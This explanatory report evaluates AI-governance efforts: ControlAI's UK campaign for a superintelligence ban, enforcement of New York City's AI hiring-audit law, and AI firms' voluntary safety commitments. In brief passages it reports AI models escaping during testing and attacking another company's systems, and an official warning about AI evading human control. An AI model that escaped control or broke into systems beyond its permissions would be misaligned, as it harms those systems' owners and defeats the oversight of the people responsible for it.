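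Whether the October amendment counts as a success for ControlAI depends on what the campaign was trying to achieve in 2026. In March, ControlAI called 2026 the year to turn its momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change". A supporter could say the amendment achieves this, and a critic could say it has little to do with superintelligence. A prediction such as "by 31 December, the government accepts a power to shut down dangerous AI systems" would have prevented the argument.

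### Thirty-one signatories per staff member

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others that recruited supporters in Britain. They divided ControlAI's 125 signatories by 16 months and by the roughly three staff who worked on Parliament, which gives about 31 signatories per staff member a year. They concluded that this was among the most efficient campaigns in the set.

They disclosed a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. This is a reason to check their arithmetic, but not to dismiss it. The table takes their figures for the seven campaigns that recruited parliamentarians and divides them by their low and high staffing estimates.

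| Campaign | Parliamentarians per year | Staff working on Parliament | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 45 | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | 17 | 0.5 to 2 | 8 to 33 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 118 | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |
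| Conservative Environment Network, at its peak | 9 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 9 | 6 to 8 | 1 to 2 |

ControlAI is near the top, but Zero Hour may be above it, depending on whether one or two people did Zero Hour's parliamentary work. ControlAI's rate is also uncertain. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September. Counting from September lowers the rate from 31 to about 25. Dividing by ControlAI's whole team of 9 to 15 people, some of whom produced publicity that helped the briefings, lowers it to between 6 and 10.

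The pool of possible signatories makes a bigger difference. The People's Pledge counted only MPs, while ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and about 46 members of the Lords, who never face an election. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year, the same as Zero Hour's average and well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. Averaging also makes older campaigns look slower, because a group that signs up most of its likely supporters in its first two years will have a low yearly average after 40. Comparing each campaign's first 16 months would be fairer.

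The comparators are all well-known and relatively successful campaigns. This makes the comparison of speed a harder test, so ControlAI's position is more impressive than it would be in a random sample. But a funder can't use this sample to estimate how often a campaign with 125 signatures goes on to change the law. That would require including campaigns that collected plenty of signatures and then failed, and few people remember those. Zero Hour has 246 supporters after more than five years and is still campaigning for its bill.

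Signatures also differ in what they commit people to. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to almost nothing, and members of the Conservative Environment Network endorsed broad principles. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as "high" commitment, which seems generous. Signatories of the statement note that scientists and company leaders have called extinction risk a global priority, say that superintelligence would compromise security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign it as a reminder of her own party's policy, and it doesn't mention a ban. Signatories of the September letter asked the prime minister to support a ban that his government opposed, which is better evidence of commitment.

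lgonza says ControlAI started with none of six advantages that other campaigns had, such as insider founders or celebrity supporters. It does seem to have started without contacts, but the government's existing promise to regulate powerful AI was an advantage, because it gave ControlAI something to ask for that wasn't new.

From this, lgonza concludes that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction. The comparison can't support that, because it includes neither the campaigns' budgets nor any estimate of how much a signature reduces the risk. It supports the narrower conclusion that a few people with no contacts can persuade many parliamentarians to sign a statement about AI.

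### "Nobody will add their name"

When ControlAI's staff showed their statement to several parliamentary staffers and MPs, García Martínez recalls, all of them predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". At times she believed them, but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed.

Her first lesson is to ask how many people the feedback came from, since two or five opinions are a small sample. Her second is to require more evidence for changing something central to the campaign than for changing a detail. The advice about sample size is sound, but ten staffers who share the same idea of what MPs will tolerate may provide little more information than one.

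The other lesson is riskier. How much an organiser cares about an idea is a reason to spend more on testing it, but it doesn't make the idea more likely to work. A founder devoted to a bad slogan could use the same rule to ignore everyone. We also hear about this warning because it turned out to be wrong, while campaigners who ignored similar advice and failed are less likely to write about it.

The kind of feedback matters more. The staffers were predicting what other people would do, and ControlAI could find out quickly by asking them. An MP's refusal to sign is much better evidence than a staffer's prediction, at least about that MP. Suppose ControlAI had decided to drop the word if the first 20 parliamentarians it briefed all refused to sign. If the true signing rate were 20 per cent, this would happen only about 1 per cent of the time, so the rule would rarely make ControlAI drop the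 word by mistake. If the rate were 5 per cent, it would happen 36 per cent of the time, and the organisers would have to decide whether 5 per cent was worth having. They should also allow for the first supporters being the hardest to get, since few people want to be alone on a controversial list.

A campaign should act on some negative feedback without waiting for a larger sample, for example if a lawyer says a proposed power already exists or several MPs independently misunderstand the same sentence.

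The signatures disprove the claim that nobody would sign a statement mentioning extinction, but they don't prove that the word helped, because a milder statement might have attracted 200 people. ControlAI could have tested this by showing each version to a random half of the parliamentarians it met. It might still have preferred 125 signatures on a statement that mentioned extinction to 200 on one that didn't, but it would have known how many signatures it was giving up by using the word.

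### Did the briefings cause the debates?

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the organisation "sparked" the two Lords debates. An evaluator cannot observe what would have happened in January 2026 without the briefings, but can use process tracing, which tests a causal account of a single case by looking for the evidence each step should have left.

For each trace, the evaluator asks how likely it would be if the account were true and how likely if it were false. Some traces must exist if the account is true. For example, if ControlAI's briefing prompted a peer to ask for a debate, the briefing must have come before the request. Evaluators call this a hoop test. An account that fails it is ruled out, though one that passes could still be false. Other traces would be surprising unless the account were true, such as an email in which the peer writes, "After our meeting I've decided to ask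 for a debate." Finding the email would almost confirm the account, so evaluators call this a smoking-gun test. Not finding it would mean little, since people often decide things without writing them down.

| Trace | What it could establish | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI met each sponsor before he asked for his debate | If it didn't, the claim is false | Both sponsors thanked ControlAI in their speeches, but neither said when the contact began |
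| The sponsor took up the subject only after meeting ControlAI | Would support the claim fairly strongly | Not true of Lord Fairfax, who had spoken about it two years earlier and long before that |
| Speakers used ControlAI's material | Would show influence on what they said | Lord Fairfax had help with his speech, and another peer credited "helpful briefings" |
| A sponsor wrote at the time that a briefing prompted his request | Would nearly prove the claim | No such message is public |

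Westminster Brief's transcript of the first debate is good evidence that ControlAI affected what speakers said. Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise the extinction threat, prevent superintelligence from being developed in Britain and seek an international ban, which is ControlAI's programme. Another speaker said that many of those in the room had already called for a prohibition, so the campaign probably also affected who attended.

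But Lord Fairfax also said that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, so he might well have asked for a debate without ControlAI, perhaps with a less detailed speech and fewer allies. Lord Hunt, who opened the second debate, thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He would be almost as likely to say this if he had thought of the debate himself and then asked for help as if ControlAI had suggested it, so by the earlier arithmetic his thanks should change our belief only a little. The claim that ControlAI "helped with" both debates is well supported, but the claim that it "sparked" them is plausible for Lord Hunt's and doubtful for Lord Fairfax's.

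The dates would be easy to find. ControlAI knows when it first met each peer, and the peers or the Lords authorities should know when each of them asked for a debate.

### Rival explanations

Most campaigns are one cause among several, so whether a campaign caused a debate by itself may be the wrong question. John Mayne, who built COM-B into a theory of change, also developed contribution analysis, a method for judging whether a programme made a difference alongside other influences. The evaluator writes out the theory of change and the rival explanations, collects existing evidence, and drafts an account of what the programme contributed. She then gathers more evidence on the weakest part of that account and revises it. Process tracing is one way to test individual links in the theory.

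The account is credible if the programme did what it planned, the expected steps followed, and other influences don't explain the result just as well. ControlAI meets the first two conditions as far as the debates, but the third is harder to meet.

| Rival explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm from AI | Speakers in the first debate mentioned deepfakes, talking toys and chatbots linked to deaths | These harms don't explain why both debates concentrated on superintelligence |
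| Warnings from security officials | Lord Fairfax began with a recent warning from the head of MI5 about AI that might evade human control | ControlAI may have drawn peers' attention to it |
| Faster progress and warnings from AI companies | Lord Hunt quoted an essay that the head of Anthropic had published that week | The essay probably came too late to prompt the debate, though earlier warnings didn't |
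| Peers' existing interest | A Lords committee had examined AI eight years before | It doesn't explain two debates in one month |
| AI agents breaking into outside systems | Supporters of the September bill cited these incidents | They became public in July, six months after the debates |

García Martínez herself names visible harm and the speed of AI development as outside causes, and expects both to matter more over time. ControlAI could still have contributed alongside them. For example, a deepfake scandal may make an MP willing to meet ControlAI, and the meeting may then turn a general worry into a specific proposal.

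The order of events also helps test the later steps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and attacked another company's systems. Sobel called for action on superintelligence after this "early warning shot", so the incident may explain why his bill attracted so much attention in September. It can't explain why he became involved, because he had tabled his amendment in March.

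lgonza's main argument for ControlAI's influence is that parliamentarians had acknowledged extinction risk this strongly only in Britain. That was a reasonable point in May, but it has weakened. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in the United States, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. Sanders's office justified it by the summer's incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). However, ControlAI had briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices by then, so the United States doesn't show what happens without ControlAI.

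The account is still weakest on what the two sponsors would have done without ControlAI. Someone from outside ControlAI could interview them, along with a few peers who spoke but had never been briefed. The interviewer should begin by asking what led them to take part, and bring up ControlAI only if they don't mention it themselves. Peers who refused to sign would be worth interviewing too, because they have less reason to be polite about the campaign.

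### What experiments on lobbying have found

Several researchers have tested lobbying with randomised experiments, mostly in the United States. Their results suggest that the measured effect of lobbying depends on who makes contact and what the evaluator counts as success.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, describe an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told a random selection of the offices about the donations. Those offices made senior policymakers available between three and four times as often as the others. This suggests that a campaign without donors is at a disadvantage in the first step, getting a meeting with senior policymakers, at least in Washington. The experiment didn't test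 whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

Pressure from constituents has affected how legislators vote. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Bergan (2009) randomised which New Hampshire state legislators received emails supporting a law on smoke-free workplaces, and found a substantial effect on their votes. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomised which Michigan legislators heard from their constituents about a bill. Being contacted raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points.

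*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports more discouraging results from four field experiments in two state legislatures. None found that lobbying changed what legislators did. These results are a good reason not to assume that a well-received briefing will lead to a vote, though they don't prove that lobbying never works. A lobbyist who spends years with a legislator may achieve things that a short experiment would miss.

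ControlAI uses both briefings and emails. Its British subscribers have sent parliamentarians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced 5 to 10 signatures directly, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. On that evidence, briefings were much better than emails for collecting signatures. The American experiments suggest that emails might still be useful when a vote is close, though British MPs are under more pressure to vote with their party than most American legislators are.

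ControlAI could run its own experiment when it enters a new country. Because it can't brief every legislator at once, it could draw lots to invite half of them in the first six months and the rest later. During those six months, a researcher would count how many in each half mention superintelligence in parliament. Suppose 5 per cent would do so without a briefing and 20 per cent would after one. If half of those invited accept, 12.5 per cent of the invited half would mention it. By the formula used for fellowships, detecting this difference would take about 220 legislators in each half, and many national parliaments are large enough.

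The main difficulty is that legislators talk to one another. If briefed legislators persuade colleagues who are still waiting, as García Martínez says happened in Britain, the two halves will look too similar and the briefings will seem less effective than they were. ControlAI could instead draw lots between parties, regions or groups of close colleagues, but it would then need more legislators.

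### Lobbying by the other side

So far, the chain includes only the people ControlAI wants to persuade. Opponents are trying to persuade the same people of the opposite, and the chain depends on the assumption that they will fail. This assumption matters most at the step from parliamentary action to law, because ministers usually decide which proposals pass in Britain.

Using official disclosures, lgonza counted more than 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the ministry then responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. These figures don't show that companies used the meetings to oppose regulation, since ministers also meet companies to discuss investment and public services.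 The comparison with ControlAI is also slightly unfair, as lgonza acknowledges, because ControlAI chose to focus on ordinary members of Parliament.

That choice may be the plan's weak point. ControlAI has shown that it can persuade backbenchers, but ministers rejected both measures its supporters proposed. The register of assumptions should therefore include "ministers will change their position if enough backbenchers ask them to". The people to ask about this are former ministers and their advisers, including the 15 former ministers who signed the September letter.

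The effects of the opposing side's efforts are just as hard to judge. Leading the Future, an American group that supports lighter regulation of AI, has raised more than $100 million to spend on elections, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Its main target in June 2026 was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who supports AI safety laws. He lost, but to a candidate who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill. A lawyer at Encode, an organisation on the other side of the debate, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group's attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

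Both sides have an interest in their version of events, and independent evaluations of campaigns over AI still seem to be rare. An evaluator of this campaign would want polls from before and after the advertisements began, and interviews with voters who changed their minds. She would also want to know whether legislators elsewhere became more cautious about proposing AI laws after seeing how much the group had spent on one race. If they did, the group could get what it wanted even if it lost most of the races it spent money on.

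## Testing whether firms do what a rule or standard assumes

A theory of change that relies on an AI law also assumes that firms will obey it. New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI laws for which researchers have checked almost every step in the theory of change. The city enacted it in late 2021, and since July 2023 it has applied to employers that use certain software to score or screen people for jobs and promotions. These employers must have an independent auditor check the software each year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the software.

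The law doesn't stop an employer from using software after an audit finds a large racial gap, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. It relies mainly on publicity. *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study of how employers responded, describes the law's theory of change: applicants can avoid employers with biased software, and employers, who also risk discrimination claims, will look for fairer products. This theory can be written as a chain of six actions.

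| Link | Who does what | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | An employer decides that the law covers its software | Employers will say they are covered even when they could avoid it |
| Audit | The employer hires an independent auditor every year | The auditor can get data on how this employer's applicants fare |
| Posting | The employer posts the results and notifies applicants | Posting a bad result is less risky than hiding it |
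| Complaint | Applicants read the notice and the audit, and report breaches to the city | Applicants can find and understand them, and can recognise a breach |
| Enforcement | The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) investigates and fines employers | Complaints reach staff who can judge an audit |
| Less bias | Employers switch to fairer software | Bad publicity or legal risk costs more than switching |

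### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as job seekers would. They checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

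An outsider can't tell whether the law covers an employer that has posted nothing, so the researchers didn't conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking it. They call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for posting nothing. The employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its software is exempt. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or have received the audit and decided to keep it private. Or it may have complied by sending notices to applicants directly, or by posting the documents somewhere the students didn't look.

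The true compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent. It would be 100 per cent if only the 14 employers with reports used covered software, and 5 per cent if all 267 did. Sending more students wouldn't narrow this range, because the missing figure is how many employers the law covers. If inspectors with the power to demand records visited 40 of the 267 at random and found covered software at 16, that would suggest about 107 covered employers in total and a compliance rate of about 13 per cent.

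The law's definition makes it especially hard to estimate how many employers are covered. Software counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same product and only one would be covered, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another said it had chosen not to use such software for New York jobs.

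The sample consisted mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about employers of warehouse staff, for example. The students also didn't apply for the jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### What the posted audits contain

The next two links are easier to examine, because the posted audits are public. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues described every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track job applicants, although the law wouldn't cover all of it.

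The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold, treating a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination.

In the Cornell sample, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of their audits. Part of the gap arises because each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3 per cent of all ratios were below 0.8 and each audit contained 20 independent ratios, about 38 per cent of audits would include at least one below 0.8.

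The audits employers posted may also be the more favourable ones. Auditors interviewed for a companion to the Cornell study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The employer probably weighed the fine, which is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, against a discrimination case, which can cost much more. The posting link is therefore weakest for employers with poor results, which are the results applicants most need to see.

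The legal risks have changed since then. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes rather than intent. In December New York State wrote such claims into its own law, National Law Review reports. The state law makes it riskier for a firm to publish an audit with bad results or to ignore one.

Even a posted audit may reveal little about the employer. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in a few it was missing for more than half. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being examined, and 28 per cent could be if those applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others.

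The city's rules also let employers pool their data with other users of the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About one report in six used "test data" instead of data from real applicants, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Most of the faults that Gerchick and colleagues found were within the rules, so an employer can complete both the audit link and the posting link without applicants learning anything about how it treats them.

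The audits are supposed to be annual, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the software, which would make a new audit unnecessary, but nobody outside those firms can tell whether they did.

### Complaints that never reached the city

Applicants are supposed to notice breaches and report them. The Cornell students had training and half an hour per employer, and they often failed to find a notice or report after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. None of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who finds no notice also can't know whether the employer is breaking the law or doesn't use the software, so the worst breach, posting nothing, is the hardest to report.

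In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

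DCWP received "very few" complaints in those two years and hadn't checked whether the hotline was passing them on, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). DCWP still told the auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the lack of complaints is hardly evidence of compliance, because the hotline was faulty and applicants can't recognise a breach.

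The main problem was probably that hardly anyone tried to complain, rather than the hotline itself. If the hotline lost three-quarters of real complaints as well, repairing it would quadruple the number received, which would still be small for a city of more than eight million people.

DCWP also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. That figure counts problems rather than companies, and nobody has fully investigated them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out bias audits, add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already posted an audit. The city had therefore checked only employers that had at least partly complied, and learned nothing about those that had not posted an audit.

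In COM-B's terms, DCWP lacked capability and opportunity. In its *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066*, it told the city council that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. But it also made little use of the help it had. DLA Piper reports that staff didn't follow the department's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether an employer might have broken the law.

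DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches, so enforcement still depended on complaints from applicants.

That may change under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, a plan to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a public warning about harmful uses of algorithms. The department also won $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash in September, in a case about workers' pay. Investigators with these resources could find out which employers use covered software, which the students couldn't do.

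### What a pilot could have shown

The first assumption to fail was that employers would say they were covered even when they could avoid doing so. The few posted reports, the 23 firms that said they were exempt and the auditors' accounts of unposted audits all suggest that it failed, but they can't show how many employers wrongly stayed silent. The step that relied on complaints would probably have failed too, even if every employer had been honest about its software.

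The city delayed the law's start twice while it wrote the rules, and those delays would have been a good time to test these assumptions. The tests below are suggestions, and their thresholds are arbitrary.

| Assumption | Test | Result that should worry the city |
|---|---|---|
| Employers will say they are covered | Give the draft definition to 30 employers known to use hiring software, and ask their lawyers whether it covers them | Fewer than half say yes |
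| Employers will post bad results | Ask ten employment lawyers what they would advise a client with a ratio of 0.6 | Most would advise against posting |
| Applicants can find the notice | Ask 20 job seekers to find it on a volunteer employer's website in ten minutes | Fewer than 15 succeed |
| Complaints reach DCWP | Make 20 test calls to the hotline | More than two go astray |
| Staff can judge an audit | Give staff ten audits, five of them with planted errors | They miss more than one |

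None of these would have taken more than a few weeks. Even five calls would almost certainly have shown that the hotline was failing, because if three-quarters of calls don't reach their destination, the chance that all five do is about one in a thousand.

The first test could have led to a better rule. The city could have required every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, and put the declarations and audits in one public register. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register of audits, mainly because it took them so long to find the reports. Adding the declarations would also solve the problem of null compliance, since an employer that declared nothing would clearly be in breach.

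Other places can still run such tests. National Law Review describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that borrows from New York's but requires only notices, not audits. It will depend even more on employers admitting they are covered and on applicants reading what they receive.

### Promises by AI developers

Much of what AI developers do about safety is voluntary, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question that could be answered yes from its own public documents up to the end of 2024.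 Two researchers scored each question separately. They agreed on 76 per cent of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than broken promises. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some signatories also barely develop models.

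High scores can also mislead. The average score for labelling AI-made images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because companies that don't make such models got the points automatically. Every company also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because all had joined the same government consortium, but the researchers weren't sure that members shared any information about risks there.

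Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined a more detailed kind of promise. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from its models. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting commitments that others have already made.

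These scores measure how much a company has promised. A company with a score of 34 per cent could be keeping every promise or none. The wording often makes this hard to check, because many companies say only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. A company can meet that commitment by briefly considering a pause and then continuing development.

California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make them vaguer. An evaluator should therefore check whether a framework's wording changed as well as whether the company followed it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

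To test practice, an evaluator can start with a promise specific enough to break and look for the records that keeping it would produce.

| Promise | What a published document can show | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test every major model for dangerous abilities before release | The company says it ran the tests | Dated test records, which an outside auditor compares with the release date |
| Restrict access to model weights | The company has a policy | The list of people with access, and an attempted break-in by hired testers |
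| Pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold | The company says it would pause | A drill in which staff receive an invented alarming result and an observer notes who stops what, and when |

The drill is useful because a company may reach the threshold only once, or never. It is weaker evidence than a real pause, since stopping work for an afternoon costs far less than delaying a product. For the other two promises, the auditor could publish a pass or fail result without revealing anything useful to a thief.

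### Would the firms have done it anyway?

A firm can comply fully with a rule or standard that has made no difference to its behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' scores, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership may help companies keep their commitments, but the six members include the largest AI developers, which probably had bigger safety teams and more journalists watching them before they joined, so they might have scored higher anyway.

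*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this problem for technical standards. In a standard, a recognised body sets out agreed rules or methods, such as how to test an AI system. Most AI standards in the United States are voluntary. Lane's chain runs from inputs (experts' time and existing research) through activities (the committee's work) to an output, the published standard. The main outcome is that firms adopt it, and the goals include faster innovation, lower costs and AI that people can justifiably trust.

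The standards body controls only the first three steps, and people in the field often treat the work as finished once the standard is published. Adoption is harder to measure than publication. Lane suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying possible adopters, and checking whether firms' published material is consistent with the standard, though a download is at most evidence of interest. If few firms adopt a standard, publicity could help if they have not heard of it, but not if it does not suit their needs.

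Lane's running example is software that combines records from different sources, such as a patient's records from a hospital, a laboratory and an insurer. Suppose a standards body publishes a way to test such software, and a researcher measures how often it attaches a record to the wrong patient. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Year before the standard | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
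| Firms that adopted it | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| Firms that didn't | 12% | 9% | −3 points |

The adopters' errors fell by four points, but not all of that can be credited to the standard. Firms without it improved by three points in the same year, perhaps because everyone had access to better AI models. Comparing the two groups only in the year after is also misleading, because the adopters were three points better that year but had already been two points better before the standard existed. Careful firms may be more likely to adopt a voluntary standard.

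Lane recommends comparing the changes instead, a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (6 − 10) − (9 − 12) = −4 + 3 = −1

On this estimate, the standard reduced errors by one percentage point. The method removes any lasting difference between the groups, but it assumes that adopters would otherwise have improved at the same rate as the other firms. An earlier year of data can help to check this. If the adopters' errors fell from 14 to 10 per cent in the year before the standard came out, and the other firms' fell from 15 to 12, the adopters were already improving by one percentage point more than the others, and the standard may have had no effect.

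The comparison is more convincing when something outside the firms' control determines which firms adopt the standard. For example, one state might require hospitals' suppliers to follow the standard while a similar neighbouring state does not. Even then, suppliers in the second state might follow it anyway, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

Lane says nobody has yet applied this approach to standards of any kind, including AI standards, although it is well established in other fields. Her report is a proposal for discussion, so it provides no evidence that any AI standard works. Her most practical advice is to start collecting data before a standard exists.

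New York didn't do this, which is one reason nobody knows whether Local Law 144 reduced bias. A researcher could compare the change in who gets hired in New York with the change in a city such as Chicago, but the law didn't require employers to publish figures from before it took effect, and the only figures since then come from employers that chose to post them. Most employers' audits can't be compared over time either, and in some of the 13 cases with reports from both years, the auditor seemed to have used data from the same period twice.

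The researcher would therefore need hiring records from employers in both cities, starting well before July 2023. Chicago would be a clean comparison only until the end of 2025, because Illinois has since banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment. The records should also cover who was hired, not just how the software scored people. An employer that abandoned its software because of the law now has people screen applicants, and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

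## Whether the method improves programmes

Writing a theory of change and testing its steps takes time that staff could spend running the programme. The most direct way to check whether this time is well spent would be to compare the results of programmes that have an explicit theory with those of similar programmes without one. Nobody seems to have done this in AI governance. The closest evidence comes from health, where researchers have compared programmes that cite a theory of behaviour with programmes that don't.

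This evidence is indirect. A theory of behaviour explains in general why people act. Social cognitive theory, for example, emphasises people's confidence that they can do something. A theory of change explains one programme, and its writer may not use any general theory. But people recommend both because working out why a programme should succeed ought to improve it.

### Health programmes with and without a theory

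Prestwich, Sniehotta and colleagues (2014), in *Does theory influence the effectiveness of health behavior interventions?*, analysed 190 tests of programmes to improve diet or exercise, with 61,649 participants. The 107 programmes that named a theory improved behaviour by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, which means the average participant did better than about 60 per cent of the comparison group. For the 83 programmes that didn't name one, the figures were 0.34 standard deviations and about 63 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that having a theory helped.

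Using the theory more thoroughly didn't clearly help either. Programmes that used a theory to tailor their content to different people had smaller effects than the rest (0.21 against 0.33). Those that used one to decide whom to admit had larger effects (0.51 against 0.29), but only eight programmes did this, and they may have admitted people who were more ready to change.

Later research has mostly found similar results. *Examining the theory‐effectiveness hypothesis* (2019) reviewed nine meta-analyses of randomised trials and found no added benefit from theory in eight. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a 2025 meta-analysis of ways to stop doctors giving low-value care, also found no credible difference from using theory.

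There are exceptions. In *Behavior Change Techniques Within Digital Interventions for the Treatment of Eating Disorders* (2024), programmes with a strong basis in theory reduced symptoms by 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for those with a weak basis. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions to Increase Preventive Care Uptake* (2026) reports significant improvements in six of nine studies that used theory and four of 13 that didn't. With so few studies, a gap at least that large in theory's favour would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time if theory made no difference.

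Supporters of theory can also point to many successful trials. *Do interventions based on behavioral theory work in the real world?* (2019) cites trials in which programmes changed behaviour by targeting things like motivation, social support and planning. Such trials can show that a programme works, but not that a similar programme without a theory would have done worse.

Research on evaluation hasn't established whether the method improves programmes. Coryn and colleagues (2011) examined 45 theory-driven evaluations, which are built around a programme's theory, to see how closely they followed the approach's principles. All 45 used the approach, so the review couldn't compare them with evaluations that didn't.

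### Money can look like theory

Suppose well-funded programmes are more likely to succeed because they can hire better staff, and more likely to have a written theory because they can pay someone to write it. In the invented example below, half of the well-funded programmes and a fifth of the poorly funded ones succeed, whether or not they have a theory.

| | Well funded | Poorly funded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
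| With a theory | 40 of 80 work | 4 of 20 work | 44% work |
| Without a theory | 10 of 20 work | 16 of 80 work | 26% work |

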